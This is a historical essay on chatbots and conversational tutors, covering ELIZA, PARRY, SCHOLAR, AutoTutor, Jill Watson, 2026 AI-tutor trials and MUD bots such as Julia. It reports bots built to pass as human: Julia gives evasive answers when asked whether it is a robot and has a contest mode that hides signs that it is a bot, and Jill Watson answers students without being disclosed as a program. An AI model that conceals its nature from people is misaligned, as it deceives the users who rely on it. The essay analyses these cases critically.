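Shrager bases the view that Weizenbaum meant ELIZA as a research platform partly on the paper's title, which calls it a program "for the study of" communication between people and machines. Shrager also points to Weizenbaum's 1962 article in the trade magazine *Datamation*, "How to make a computer appear intelligent", with the emphasis on "appear". The article describes a simple strategy for gomoku, a game played on a Go board, but Weizenbaum was less interested in the strategy than in the "wonderful illusion of spontaneity" it gave observers.

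He wrote there that anyone who makes an artificially intelligent program is setting out to fool some observers for some time. He proposed measuring success as the percentage of observers fooled multiplied by the time they took to catch on. The article shows that he was thinking about the people watching a program before he wrote ELIZA, though not that he planned to run experiments on them.

In his 1966 paper on ELIZA, Weizenbaum proposed experiments in which people would believe that a human at another typewriter was replying. Researchers could gradually make the script worse to see when people stopped believing this. They could also tell people from the start that they were talking to a machine and ask what they came to believe about it. Weizenbaum added that some people had been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He called this "a striking form of Turing's test" and asked what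 experimental design would make it more rigorous. He also worried about the practical consequences, because people were increasingly basing important decisions on what computers printed.

Shrager also cites as evidence an outline for another paper, signed by Weizenbaum and found in his archives at MIT. The outline proposes experiments with ELIZA and begins with the observation that people can feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment of what they said.

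However, the experiments take up one paragraph of the 1966 paper, and most of the rest is about processing text. In the 1967 paper, Weizenbaum wrote that much of his motivation came from trying to program a computer to understand what a person might say to it, an ordinary aim for an artificial intelligence researcher. He gave a different account again when the historian Pamela McCorduck interviewed him for her 1979 book. He said he had wanted a setting where ignorance would not spoil the illusion of understanding, and compared it to cocktail-party talk, in which people reply appropriately to things they have not really followed.

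Shrager is probably right that Weizenbaum built ELIZA partly to study misinterpretation, and that later writers forgot this. The claim that this was his main purpose is harder to support, because he gave several reasons at the time and never carried out the experiments. His colleagues at MIT mostly explored ELIZA as a tutor. Psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital, however, used it to study conversation, because a program could hold one side of a dialogue constant while they observed the other.

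### The copies and the lost original

Weizenbaum published his method and the DOCTOR script but not the program's code. Soon afterwards Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the nearby engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, read the paper and wrote his own version to learn the programming language Lisp. The firm helped build the ARPAnet, the network from which the internet grew, and Cosell's version spread through it to universities. The computer that ran Weizenbaum's original never joined the network.

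Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in MAD, a language for the MIT system, together with SLIP, his own set of list-handling tools. For about fifty years, people in the field believed he had written it in Lisp, because the published script looked like Lisp, which was becoming the usual language of artificial intelligence research.

The public mostly encountered a third version, which Shrager had written in BASIC in 1973. The magazine *Creative Computing* printed it in 1977, the year the Apple II and two other popular home computers appeared. It was only a couple of pages long, so hobbyists could type it in and change it, and hundreds more copies followed.

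In 2021 Shrager and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley opened a box of Weizenbaum's papers labelled "computer conversations" and found a printout of the original ELIZA code, along with early versions of the DOCTOR script. The box also held many previously unknown conversations, some of which Weizenbaum had edited by hand. In *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, Shrager (2021) thanked Weizenbaum's estate for allowing anyone to use the code.

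Getting ELIZA to run took much longer. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team restored it on a simulated IBM 7094, the computer model Weizenbaum had used. Text-recognition software could not handle the old listings, so two of the team typed in most of the roughly 2,600 lines by hand. The team also had to write replacements for several missing functions. At its first trial, ELIZA asked for the user's problem, accepted the line "Men are all alike" and then crashed, a fault the team traced to a missing zero.

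On 21 December 2024, ELIZA was running again. With the published script, it reproduced the 1966 sample conversation almost exactly. One of the two exceptions involved the word "I'm", which the published program could change to "you are" before looking for another rule. The recovered code lacks this step, so Lane and colleagues had to type "I am" instead. The code must therefore be a slightly different version from the one in the paper.

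The restored program also crashes if a user types a number, as in "you are 999 today", and the team left this fault in place to keep the program authentic. They also found an almost undocumented teaching mode. Typing a plus sign let the user add or change ELIZA's rules without leaving the program. Weizenbaum's remark about a "teacher" evidently referred to a person using this mode.

The restoration confirms that a program of this kind could produce the replies in the sample conversation, but it can't show how Weizenbaum chose the user's lines or how many less successful conversations he left out.

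### The ELIZA effect

Later writers used the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling because its words resemble a person's. The term covers both users who believe a human is typing the replies and users who know the replies come from a program but still respond as though it understood. There is little evidence from the 1960s for either reaction.

The main evidence that people mistook ELIZA for a human is Weizenbaum's remark in 1966 that some were hard to convince otherwise. He did not say how many, what they had been told beforehand, or how long they took to change their minds. The following year he mentioned that users were instructed, before their first conversation with DOCTOR, to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a real psychiatrist and never step out of the role. This complicates the evidence, because anyone who then wrote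 to ELIZA as if to a psychiatrist was following instructions.

The best-known evidence for the second reaction is Weizenbaum's story about his secretary, which he told in the 1967 paper. She had watched him work on the program for a long time and asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He took this as evidence of how well the program maintained the illusion of understanding.

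Weizenbaum published the story about his secretary soon after the event and in his own words, so there is little reason to doubt that something like it happened. But he is the only witness, he did not name her, and no account of hers is known. He also wrote that she knew she was talking to a machine. She may have asked him to leave the room because she felt the program understood her, but the request would be just as natural if she was typing about personal matters and did not want her employer to read them.

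Later accounts have changed the story of Weizenbaum's secretary asking him to leave. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* adds the motive that she wanted to continue in private. The title of IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* turns one woman's polite question into a demand from people in general. In Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*, the woman types the lines about the boyfriend from the sample conversation just before she asks him to leave, though Weizenbaum never said his secretary typed them.

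In another version, she is furious to learn that Weizenbaum could read everyone's conversations. He described such a protest in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, but as a separate incident, and he did not attribute it to her. His daughter Miriam disliked the story because she thought her father had treated a person's need to express her feelings as foolishness.

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who worked with ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968, explained such reactions differently. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs this unpublished research from his archive. Garfinkel believed that people in any conversation assume the other party is competent and look for a reading that makes sense of each reply. When ELIZA contributed too little, users did extra work to make the exchange meaningful, and that effort could make the exchange more satisfying.

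In earlier experiments he had given people random yes-or-no answers, and they were often more satisfied with these. For ELIZA and a similar program, LYRIC, he wrote scripts he could disrupt to find out which habits kept a conversation going, so the message "Machine Down" was a result he wanted.

Garfinkel's explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that ELIZA's users were deluded. It accounts for people who knew what the program was, and it agrees with what Weizenbaum had written about speakers supplying the meaning. Sherry Turkle, another sociologist, later observed that many users avoided questions that would make the program talk nonsense. They were protecting the illusion, which implies that they knew it was one. A few people may still have been fooled, as Weizenbaum reported.

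### Weizenbaum's case against computer therapists

In his 1976 book, Weizenbaum drew a much stronger conclusion, that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He had also become alarmed by professionals who saw DOCTOR as a step towards automatic therapy. One was Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had advised him on SLIP. In 1966, Colby and two colleagues had suggested that a computer might treat several hundred patients an hour.

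Weizenbaum at first responded mildly to Colby's proposal to use such programs with real patients. In 1967 he wrote that psychotherapy was not his field and that technical problems would delay such use for a very long time. By 1976 he had a moral objection that better technology would not resolve. He called the idea of computer psychotherapy obscene and argued that some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans", including those that depend on respect, understanding or love between people.

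Weizenbaum had already made part of the argument in the 1967 paper, where he wrote that people understand each other through what they have lived through, and that even two humans can do so only to a limited extent. He concluded then that a machine could understand well enough for some purposes and not for others. In the book he insisted that a machine should not serve certain purposes at all. He argued that a therapist or a judge has to respond to another person as a person, which a computer cannot do because it has not lived a human life.

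Colby and his colleagues had argued that mental hospitals did not have enough therapists and that a program could reach patients who would otherwise get no help. They expected human therapists to remain and use the program as a tool. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent". He thought using a computer as a therapist would be moral if it cured people, although computer science was not yet advanced enough.

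McCarthy thought the use of computer programs as therapists should depend on their results. This is a strong argument if the purpose of therapy is to relieve suffering, since it would be hard to deny an effective treatment to a patient with no alternative. It does not answer Weizenbaum's objection, because he thought patients were also owed understanding from another person. But Weizenbaum still needed to explain why a patient who knowingly preferred a program should be refused one, and the ELIZA anecdotes could not help him do so, because his secretary had known she was talking to a program.

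### PARRY

Colby had also been working on computer models of mental illness. In 1971 he produced PARRY, which played a paranoid patient. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (Pereira, Coheur and colleagues, 2016) describes its architecture as similar to ELIZA's, with the important addition of a state of mind. So the same remark could get different replies, depending on what the interviewer had said before.

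PARRY used three variables to represent fear, anger and mistrust. It checked each of the interviewer's remarks for threats, insults and sensitive subjects. A threat raised fear, an insult raised anger, and either could add to mistrust. If the interviewer kept to harmless subjects, fear and anger soon fell, but mistrust fell much more slowly. These variables helped determine the reply, so a question that got a civil answer at the start of an interview might get a hostile one after an insult.

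PARRY's character had quarrelled with a bookmaker and believed that gangsters were after him, and the program tried to steer the conversation toward this story. When it could not interpret a remark, it replied that it did not understand or proposed a change of subject, as a human patient plausibly might. In 1972 computer scientists connected PARRY to a version of ELIZA, so that the simulated patient and doctor could talk without a person on either side.

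To test the model, Colby and his colleagues had psychiatrists interview both PARRY and real patients by teletype. They then mailed transcripts to other psychiatrists and asked which interviews were with the program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right and 20 were wrong. Computer scientists given the same task did no better, with 32 right out of 67.

These results are what guessing would produce, even though the psychiatrists were experts in the behaviour that PARRY imitated. But they read interviews that someone else had conducted, so they could not ask questions that might have exposed the program. They also compared it with people whose illness could explain odd or evasive replies, much as whimsy did for Weintraub's program in 1991.

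In a 1974 letter to the journal that had published his ELIZA paper, Weizenbaum parodied the idea that a program can explain an illness just by matching a patient's replies. He announced a model of an autistic child that gave no response to anything a person typed, and suggested that an electric typewriter with no computer attached would be enough to run it. The parody works against that idea, but it is unfair to PARRY's design, because Colby had at least specified a process that could turn an insult into a hostile answer.

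Colby replied to his critics the same year. Pereira and colleagues report that he divided the task of modelling a paranoid patient into being paranoid, being a patient and being a person. He thought PARRY did reasonably well at the first two but knew too little about the world to succeed as a person.

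## Programs that teach by conversation

A tutoring program has to tell students whether they are right, so it needs more knowledge than PARRY, which played a suspicious patient and could refuse to answer or change the subject. In the late 1960s a small group at MIT's Education Research Center tried to turn ELIZA into such a tutor. Edwin Taylor, a physicist, used it to tutor students in special relativity. Walter Daniels helped with the programming and wrote scripts. Paul Hayward, an undergraduate whom Taylor supervised, wrote a thesis on the project and then a manual for other scriptwriters.

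In *The Uses of Computers in Education* (1966), Patrick Suppes, a Stanford philosopher who developed teaching programs, predicted that within a few years computers would give millions of schoolchildren "a tutor as well-informed and responsive as Aristotle".

### ELIZA as a physics tutor

The original ELIZA could only turn a user's sentence into a reply. In the teaching version, a script could also run a small program once it had matched a sentence. In *ELIZA Scriptwriter's Manual*, Hayward (1968) described scripts with one part for keywords and patterns and another for instructions in a programming language that Weizenbaum had developed. Each pattern sent the computer to a labelled point in the instructions, where it might print a remark, do a calculation or change a stored value. A script could store a student's score, for example, and use it to choose harder or easier material.

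Hayward's first example was a guessing game about a wooden object found in a house, with "chair" as the answer. If the student types "the floor", ELIZA finds no keyword and prompts the student to try again. If the student types "It is not a chair", the sentence fits a pattern that requires "not", then exactly one word, then "chair", so ELIZA types "You are wrong. It is a chair." ELIZA tries a looser pattern only if this one fails. The looser pattern accepts any sentence containing "chair" and produces the reply "You are right."

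The script therefore handles a negative that DOCTOR would have mishandled, but only because Hayward anticipated it. Under the same rules, if a student typed "It isn't a chair", ELIZA would wrongly reply "You are right. It is a chair."

Taylor's tutorials were much longer. A student answered some opening questions from the computer, read about the topic, tried a few exercises and then discussed them with ELIZA. *Computers in Physics Instruction*, a survey by Schwarz, Kromhout and Edwards published in *Physics Today* in 1969, included one of these discussions. In the exercise, the student had to show that any four-vector, a quantity with one time component and three space components, takes one of three simple forms for an observer moving at the right velocity.

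The student let the computer pick the example, (5, 2, −2, 1). The space part has length √(2² + 2² + 1²) = 3, so the student turned the axes to line up with it and got (5, 0, 0, 3). The student also found that moving at three fifths of the speed of light removes the last component, leaving (4, 0, 0, 0), one of the three forms, and ELIZA marked each step right.

ELIZA did less well when an answer could be phrased in many ways. It asked how the components for one observer relate to those for another, and the student replied with a correct statement about a quantity that is the same for both. ELIZA typed "Not programmed, try another answer." When it asked which direction the velocity should take, the student typed "in the direction of r", which was probably the expected answer. ELIZA typed an apology for not being able to interpret this and gave the answer. When it offered another example at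 the end, the student typed "why not". ELIZA treated this as a refusal and said goodbye.

At least the program signalled most of its failures, as Weizenbaum thought a useful program should. Taylor counted the experiment a success because the students he interviewed preferred it to lectures. He had also wanted them to direct the discussion, but they showed little interest in leading and felt that the computer was in charge. Hayward (1967), in *Flexible discussion under student control in the ELIZA computer program*, had worked on the same problem by breaking a tutorial on a paradox in relativity into small units of discussion.

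Schwarz and colleagues had better evidence of learning than interviews, which show only whether students liked a tutor. At their own university, Florida State, two groups of first-year students took a whole physics course by computer. The machine quizzed them on their reading, directed them to recorded lectures and films, and then asked questions about those. It made little attempt at conversation. On average, these students did at least as well in the same examinations as those who attended lectures. Several thought the method best suited people who were good at "digging things out" for themselves, and they still wanted human helpers nearby.

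Some scripts covered subjects other than physics. *Reading ELIZA* (Marino and Berry, 2024) lists several by Daniels, including one that discussed a poem by Barry Spacks with the student. To see whether the original ELIZA could have done something similar, Shrager (2024) had ChatGPT supply statements about George Orwell's *Animal Farm* and attached them to keywords in an ELIZA script. Some exchanges worked, but when he typed that he had to discuss the book for a class, the word "class" triggered a long statement about the oppression of the working class. A tutor that reacts to one sentence at a time cannot lead a student through an argument, and the MIT group's additions were meant to fix this.

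Later versions of ELIZA could run several scripts at once and pass information between them, according to Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025). They also found evidence that ELIZA was used for teaching at both MIT and Harvard. They have not found the code for the teaching system, but some scripts and printouts survive, along with Hayward's manual.

### SCHOLAR and questions from both sides

Every question in an ELIZA tutorial, and every answer it could recognise, had to be written into the script beforehand. Most teaching programs of the time had the same limit. In 1970 Jaime Carbonell of Bolt Beranek and Newman, where Cosell had written his copy of ELIZA, described a way round it. His program SCHOLAR taught the geography of South America from a network of facts. Carbonell argued that a program with such a network could generate its own questions and their answers, and could also answer the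 student's questions.

*Comparison of Two Teaching Strategies in Computer-Assisted Instruction* (Collins, 1974) printed part of SCHOLAR's entry for Chile. The entry lists Chile as a country, with Santiago as its capital and Argentina to its east. Many of the items, such as Santiago, have their own entries, so the program can move from a country to its capital and then to facts about that city. Each fact also has an importance rating, with 10 as the highest.

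SCHOLAR could use the fact that Santiago is the capital of Chile to ask a student for the capital, check the reply, or answer a student who asked the same question. An ELIZA scriptwriter would have had to prepare for each of these separately.

Researchers call this mixed initiative, meaning that either side can ask a question or change the topic. One high-school student used it to get help with a question. When SCHOLAR asked for the capital of Chile, the student asked for some cities in Chile. SCHOLAR listed eight, beginning with Santiago, and invited the student to answer or ask something else. The student typed "Santiago," and SCHOLAR replied, "Very good."

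SCHOLAR's language processing was still limited. When asked what Chile was, a student typed "country in South America", and the program checked only for the word "country". Another answer mentioned the "Atacama dessert". SCHOLAR accepted "Atacama" and replied that it didn't think "dessert" was correct.

Because the facts were separate from the rules for teaching them, Collins could compare two ways of teaching the same content. The tutorial method, which he based on recordings of human tutors, began with questions to find out what the student knew. It added related facts after a mistake and later went over the material again in more depth. The other method presented a block of facts and then tested the student on it. Collins suspected that this led students to repeat what they had just read, without the effort that makes people remember.

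Collins ran three experiments with eight students in each. Every student studied two countries by the tutorial method and two by the block method, and took a written test before and after. From one experiment to the next, Collins made the block method more like the tutorial method to see which differences mattered. Students learned significantly more from the tutorial method in the first two experiments. In the third, the remaining advantage was too small to be statistically significant.

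Most of the benefit came from the second, deeper pass through the material, a kind of review that a program could provide without conversation. Letting students ask questions, the feature that made SCHOLAR most like a conversation, added little, and so did relating new facts to what they already knew. With so few students, Collins could easily have missed a modest benefit from either.

### AutoTutor and the missing parts of an answer

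Most of SCHOLAR's questions could be answered with a word or a short list. Explanations are harder to judge, since two students can both be right without using the same words. In the late 1990s the psychologist Arthur Graesser and his colleagues at the University of Memphis built AutoTutor to discuss explanations with students. It spoke through an animated head, and students typed their responses. The first version taught computer literacy and a later one taught physics.

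For each question, the designers wrote a few statements that a good answer should contain, which they called expectations. They also listed common misconceptions. In one physics question, a light car and a heavy truck collide head-on, and the student is asked which vehicle experiences the greater force and which undergoes the greater change in motion. In a good answer, the student explains that the two forces are equal, but that the car's motion changes more because the car has less mass.

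AutoTutor compared students' words with these statements by latent semantic analysis. This method uses a large collection of text to give every word a long list of numbers, or vector, so that words from similar contexts have similar vectors. Adding up the vectors of the words in a sentence gives a vector for the sentence. If *a* stands for the student's answer and *b* for an expectation, their similarity is

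cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the sentences have little in common. AutoTutor treats the expectation as covered when the result is above a set threshold.

Suppose a student types that the truck hits harder because it is heavier. This resembles a listed misconception, so AutoTutor corrects it. The expectation about equal forces is still missing, so the program gives a hint by asking about the forces the vehicles exert on each other. If that doesn't help, it tries a prompt, a sentence missing only the word "equal". If the student still can't supply the word, AutoTutor states the point itself. It then turns to the car's change in motion, and finishes with a summary once every expectation is covered.

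Adding vectors ignores word order, so the method on its own can't distinguish "the truck pushes the car" from "the car pushes the truck", which can matter a lot in physics. The method was still adequate for AutoTutor because the program only had to find which of a few prepared statements was closest to a student's answer, and its next hint gave the student another chance.

Person and Graesser (2002), in *Human or Computer? AutoTutor in a Bystander Turing Test*, showed students excerpts from tutoring sessions in which either AutoTutor or a human tutor had supplied the next remark, and the students could not tell which. Around the same time, Sibun, in *Beyond Dialogue*, described Robin, a bot that was supposed to teach evaporation in an online text world but was still learning to join a conversation and leave it politely.

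AutoTutor's early evaluations found average learning gains of about 0.8 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 79th percentile if scores follow a bell curve. That is a large effect for any teaching method, but it depended heavily on the comparison group, which in some cases was students who had read a textbook or had not studied the topic at all.

VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues (2007) made a tougher comparison in *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* Some students talked to a tutor, and others read a short text with the same content. The readers often learned just as much. Tutoring had a clear advantage when beginners studied material written for more advanced students, presumably because they needed help to follow it. So some of AutoTutor's original gain probably came from its carefully chosen content, which a few pages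 of text could also have provided.

### Jill Watson

In January 2016 Ashok Goel, a professor at Georgia Tech, and his team introduced a program called Jill Watson as a teaching assistant on the discussion forum of his online course on artificial intelligence. They had built it with IBM's Watson software, and they did not tell the students that it was a program. The course had about 300 students, who posted some 10,000 messages a term, more than Goel and his human assistants could easily handle.

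The team gave the program questions and answers from earlier terms, sorted into categories. As Goel and Polepeddi (2016) explained in *Jill Watson*, it assigned each new question to a category and looked up the matching answer. It posted the answer only if its confidence in the category was above 97 per cent. Human assistants handled the rest.

At first, the program relied too much on keywords. When one student wanted to organise a meeting to go over the video lessons, the program recommended a textbook to accompany them. The team therefore had it post to a private forum, where human assistants could check its answers. By the end of March it was replying to students directly, mostly on routine matters such as assignments and file formats.

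Goel told the class in late April that Jill was a computer program. Georgia Tech reported that the students were delighted, and one had been planning to nominate Jill for a teaching award. At least one other student had already wondered on the forum whether Jill was a computer. Goel used more programs that autumn and told students that some of the assistants were artificial, without saying which. By the end of term about half of them had identified one of the programs, but far fewer had spotted another, and a few mistook human assistants for programs.

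Jill's success is weaker evidence of conversational ability than it may seem. Students wanted to know about their assignments and had no reason to test whether a person was answering. They never saw the program attempt questions on which its confidence was low, and since several assistants shared the forum, nobody expected Jill to answer everything. A person with a good list of frequently asked questions could have written the same replies. The program could still save staff time, but student satisfaction and correct answers about file formats don't show that anyone learned more about artificial intelligence.

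The students' good humour does not settle whether Goel should have told them sooner that Jill was a bot. They were taking a course on artificial intelligence, and the stakes were low. A student who had confided in Jill about failing the course might have felt differently. California did not pass its law requiring some bots to identify themselves until 2018.

### Three trials in 2026

Large language models removed many of the old limits. A tutor built on one can respond to a student's explanation that nobody anticipated and rephrase its own. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 gave students such tutors, and the results differed widely.

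The best result came from Sierra Leone, where teachers led students in using a tutor based on Google's Gemini model during eight weeks of lessons. *Measuring the Impact of Learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) reported that mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The company put this at more than a year of typical progress. Students who were already strong gained most.

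Oreopoulos and Low (August 2026) studied Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with an AI tutor added, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. They reported in *One Click Away* that students seldom used the tutor and that the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) covers 30 instructors at an American university. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

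The Tennessee result is the easiest to explain, because students hardly opened the tutor and it couldn't do much for them. The trial is therefore better evidence about the effect of making a tutor available than about the effect of being tutored. Taylor's students had also been slow to take charge of their own learning. In Sierra Leone, teachers organised the sessions and students did not have to decide for themselves to ask for help, which may be the main reason for the better result there.

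Lack of use can't explain a fall in grades, though. The university students may have let the tutor do work they would otherwise have done themselves, and so got less practice. Collins had the same worry about repeating facts straight after reading them, but it is stronger here because a language model can supply the whole solution. A fluent, patient tutor might make the problem worse if students mistake following its explanation for being able to produce one. But a drop in final grades doesn't show how students used the tutor, and it could have other causes, such as instructors changing how they taught once the tutor was available.

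The trials also used different measures. The Sierra Leone trial used mathematics scores, while university grades can reflect coursework and each instructor's marking as well as knowledge. The students differed in age, country and what they would have done without the tutor. Google DeepMind was testing its own company's product, so an independent repeat would be useful, though random assignment makes the result harder to dismiss.

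Averaging the three results into a verdict on AI tutors would be a mistake, and the tutor with the best conversation may not teach best. AutoTutor's individual remarks could pass for a human tutor's, yet it could still teach no better than a short text. Collins's approach is more promising. A trial could give every class the same language model and vary only whether a teacher leads the sessions, or whether the tutor withholds solutions until students have tried a problem. A later test without the tutor would measure what students could do on their own.

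## Bots among people on MUDs, IRC and Usenet

Robin, the bot that was supposed to teach evaporation, had to join conversations already under way. Other programs had been doing this since about 1990 on MUDs, IRC and Usenet, and many of the people who encountered them did not expect to be talking to a program.

MUDs ("multi-user dungeons") are shared worlds made of text. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2000) describes LambdaMOO, one of the longest-running MUDs, which Pavel Curtis of the Xerox PARC laboratory founded in 1990. It takes the form of a mansion, where players move from room to room and read what others in the same room type. They can type actions as well as speech, so everyone in the room might read that a player named Buster is tearing his hair out. Players also build the rooms and objects.

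Internet Relay Chat (IRC) has no scenery, only channels where people chat live. Whoever creates a channel gets "ops", the power to remove or ban others. Usenet, where "Bot-haters Unite!" appeared, is slower. People post messages to discussion groups called newsgroups, and servers around the world pass on copies.

On all three services, people knew each other mainly as names and text, so a program that could send text looked much like any other user.

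### Julia

Michael Mauldin, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, began work on a family of MUD bots in November 1989 and put one of them, Julia, online in January 1990. He used the word "chatterbots" in the title of his 1994 paper, and according to Internet Underground's *Invasion of the Internet Imposters* (1996), Julia's makers called it the first chatterbot. Julia shared most of its code with Colin, a basic version that Mauldin gave away, so other people could run their own variants.

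The fullest account of Julia is *What's An Agent, Anyway?* (1993) by Foner, who worked at the MIT Media Laboratory. Julia ran on a workstation in Pittsburgh and logged in to a MUD as a human player would. When a player paged it, it walked over, room by room, and could then give directions. It had visited 1,605 rooms on Time Traveller, the MUD where Foner met it, and could list the moves to get from one to another. As a newcomer, Foner relied on it so much that he once gave up on a visit because Julia was offline.

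Julia had to make its map in advance. It paused for a second or two between moves to avoid overloading the server, so exploring only after a player asked for directions would have taken far too long. It therefore spent most of its time wandering. It always walked to a room instead of jumping straight there, because walking was a better check that the map was still right.

Julia's wandering also let it provide other services. Many MUDs had no mail system, so Julia carried messages, at one point 144 of them for 98 players. It regularly checked the list of connected players and delivered a message when the recipient appeared. Players on this kind of MUD had to pay to build things, which kept the database from outgrowing the disk. Julia found money lying around and gave some of it to people who asked. It told Foner that he was too new and should try again in an hour, and later gave him 22 pennies.

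Julia also recorded what players said and repeated it to others on request. It could report when and where it had last seen someone, and how that person had described themselves. Players who asked it to sing got a song that warned them it was "always logging on the sly".

Julia conversed using patterns hardly more complicated than ELIZA's. Foner's chapter *A peek at Julia's implementation* prints some of the code Julia shared with Colin. One pattern matches "are", "you" and "robot" in that order, with any characters in between. It is one of 24 patterns for recognizing when someone asks whether the bot is a machine. If any of them matches, the program picks an evasive answer at random. The pattern would also match an unrelated question such as "Where are the maps you got from the robot?"

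Julia also ignored any words its patterns did not include. When Foner offered it some cake with glass shards, it thanked him and said it adored cake. If nothing matched, it might claim that the text had scrolled off its screen, or bring up ice hockey, its topic in one year's Loebner contest. Mauldin also added a mode for the contest that hid some obvious signs that Julia was a bot. Julia normally gave its age as the time since it was created, about two and a half years, but in contest mode it answered 21 years and 6 months.

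Unlike ELIZA, Julia could give players facts, so they had practical reasons to talk to it. Foner thought its human manner also made it more useful, because people asked it questions that they would never have looked up in a manual.

### Barry, Lara and the 'bot spot

Most MUD players were young men, and Julia had a woman's name. A large share of the bot's code detected and deflected sexual advances. Foner's chapter *A sociological look at muds, Julia, and those who interact with her* reproduces Mauldin's log of a player he called Barry, who pursued Julia for thirteen days in July 1992.

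Barry noticed early on that Julia answered too quickly and kept asking how it did so. Julia once replied that it had PMS, which was probably a mistake rather than a joke or an evasion. Barry had asked, "How do you do it", and Colin's code treats any sentence containing "how", "do" and "you" in that order as small talk about how someone is feeling.

On 20 July, the twelfth day, Barry asked Julia whether it was synthetic. The next day Julia asked whether it had convinced him yet that it was a computer, and he decided it must be real. Later in that conversation he changed his mind, and on 22 July he asked the other players. One told him "it's all macros", meaning stored commands, but the log does not show whether Barry understood. Foner could not decide whether Julia had passed a Turing test or Barry had failed one.

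Barry began to doubt Julia before the thirteen days ended. Mauldin also cut about half of the exchanges from the log, mostly the more indecent ones, so it is a poor measure of how convincing Julia was. Barry wanted a girlfriend, so he had a reason to make allowances for Julia, much as ELIZA's users had made sense of its weaker replies.

Lara had met Julia only about a week before Foner interviewed her. She took it for a hockey fan who, strangely, had not heard of the Stanley Cup, the sport's main trophy in North America. Foner did not correct her. After the interview she talked to Julia again and worked out within five or ten minutes that it was a bot, because it kept repeating its questions. The interview probably helped by giving her a reason to look more closely.

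She had earlier wondered whether Julia had a disability, and had tried to be patient. Once she knew Julia was a bot, she felt superior to it and quizzed it to make sure she was. She told Foner that she would be polite to a bot but would not try to befriend it, because it could not become attached to her.

Lara found Julia boring and had been avoiding it, so she never discovered that it could give directions from a map of the whole MUD. She might have thought to ask for them if Julia had seemed a little less human. Although Lara was mildly annoyed rather than hurt, her experience is the best evidence in Foner's study against making a useful program pass for a person.

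Other players warned newcomers that Julia was a bot. Robyn Kozierok, a colleague of Foner's, already knew this when she first tried Julia, but about half the players she met in the next two or three hours told her anyway. Experienced players could often spot a bot without talking to it by checking the list of connected players, which showed how long each had been connected and how long each had been idle. Bots usually reconnected first after a server crashed, so a name with the longest connection and only a few seconds of idleness was said to be in "the 'bot spot". This method could fail. On one MUD, the name in that spot belonged to a friend of Foner's, whose computer reconnected him automatically.

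Some players who knew Julia was a bot were still fond of it. Linda Julien, the experienced programmer who told Foner about Julia, said she missed it when it was offline for months. Others tired of it, and according to Internet Underground, players held a mock "Kill Julia" contest in 1993. Foner believed that most people did not mind finding out that Julia was a bot, but he gave no figures. He also described too few cases in detail to show how often Julia fooled people.

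### Why Foner called Julia an agent

Foner wrote his paper partly because software companies had begun to sell ordinary programs as agents. One of them, Magnet, was essentially a tool for finding and moving files. When the journalist Steven Levy typed a destination folder's name with the wrong capitalization, Magnet moved everything it had found to the trash without telling him.

Foner holds that an agent has to do some things on its own initiative, and that it should learn and remember how its user wants things done. The user and the agent also need to be able to discuss and agree on what the agent will do. Because delegating a task means giving up control of it, users have to weigh their trust in the agent against the harm a mistake would do. It helps if the agent can still do part of the job when it misunderstands.

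Foner's definition is much stricter than Franklin and Graesser's later one, which includes thermostats. Foner excluded a car's automatic gearbox, which acts by itself, because nobody has a conversation with it. He also excluded ELIZA because, although it could converse, it had no task and no independence.

Julia met most of the conditions easily. It explored without instructions, and a player who got an odd reply could ask again. Foner found its directions reliable, though sometimes slightly out of date. It was weaker at adapting to individuals. Apart from email addresses, it mostly remembered who had attacked it, and it refused to speak to them for days unless they paid it about a hundred pennies.

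It is also unclear whose agent Julia was. A player who gave it a message to deliver had delegated a task, but no player had asked it to map the MUD or record conversations. Foner's standard of trust was also easy to meet, since a mistake on a MUD did little harm. He made this point himself and doubted that anyone would accept such behaviour in a cockpit.

Foner thought people would one day have to ask whether a program was behaving properly around other people. Isbell and colleagues at AT&T's research laboratory had to ask this about Cobot, a successor to Julia that ran on Curtis's MUD. Cobot counted how often users talked to, hugged or kicked one another, and after a month it began to answer questions about these counts. Before that, about 3 in every 1,000 events in its room had involved someone addressing it. The figure soon rose above 50, more than double that of the next most popular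 character.

Cobot only reported what people were already doing in public, but players started comparing their scores and competing for a higher place on its list of favourite playmates. One complained that another player did not like him nearly as much as he liked her. Isbell and colleagues had not expected such strong effects and had to add some controls.

### Runaway copies and stolen channels

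Bots could also cause trouble without anyone mistaking them for people. *Bots Are Hot!* (Leonard, 1996) describes Pt. MOOt, an experimental city on a MUD run by Allan Alford, a student at the University of Texas. At one point more than half its inhabitants were bots, including beggars who would not leave until someone gave them money. In 1994 its Barney bots, men in purple dinosaur suits who wandered around singing "I Love You, You Love Me", began to multiply faster than players could kill them, and Alford had to step in.

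Some human players gave their software a one-line rule to greet anyone who greeted them. The rule was harmless in itself, but it didn't specify when to stop. According to Internet Underground, when two such players met, their computers could exchange thousands of greetings while their owners watched.

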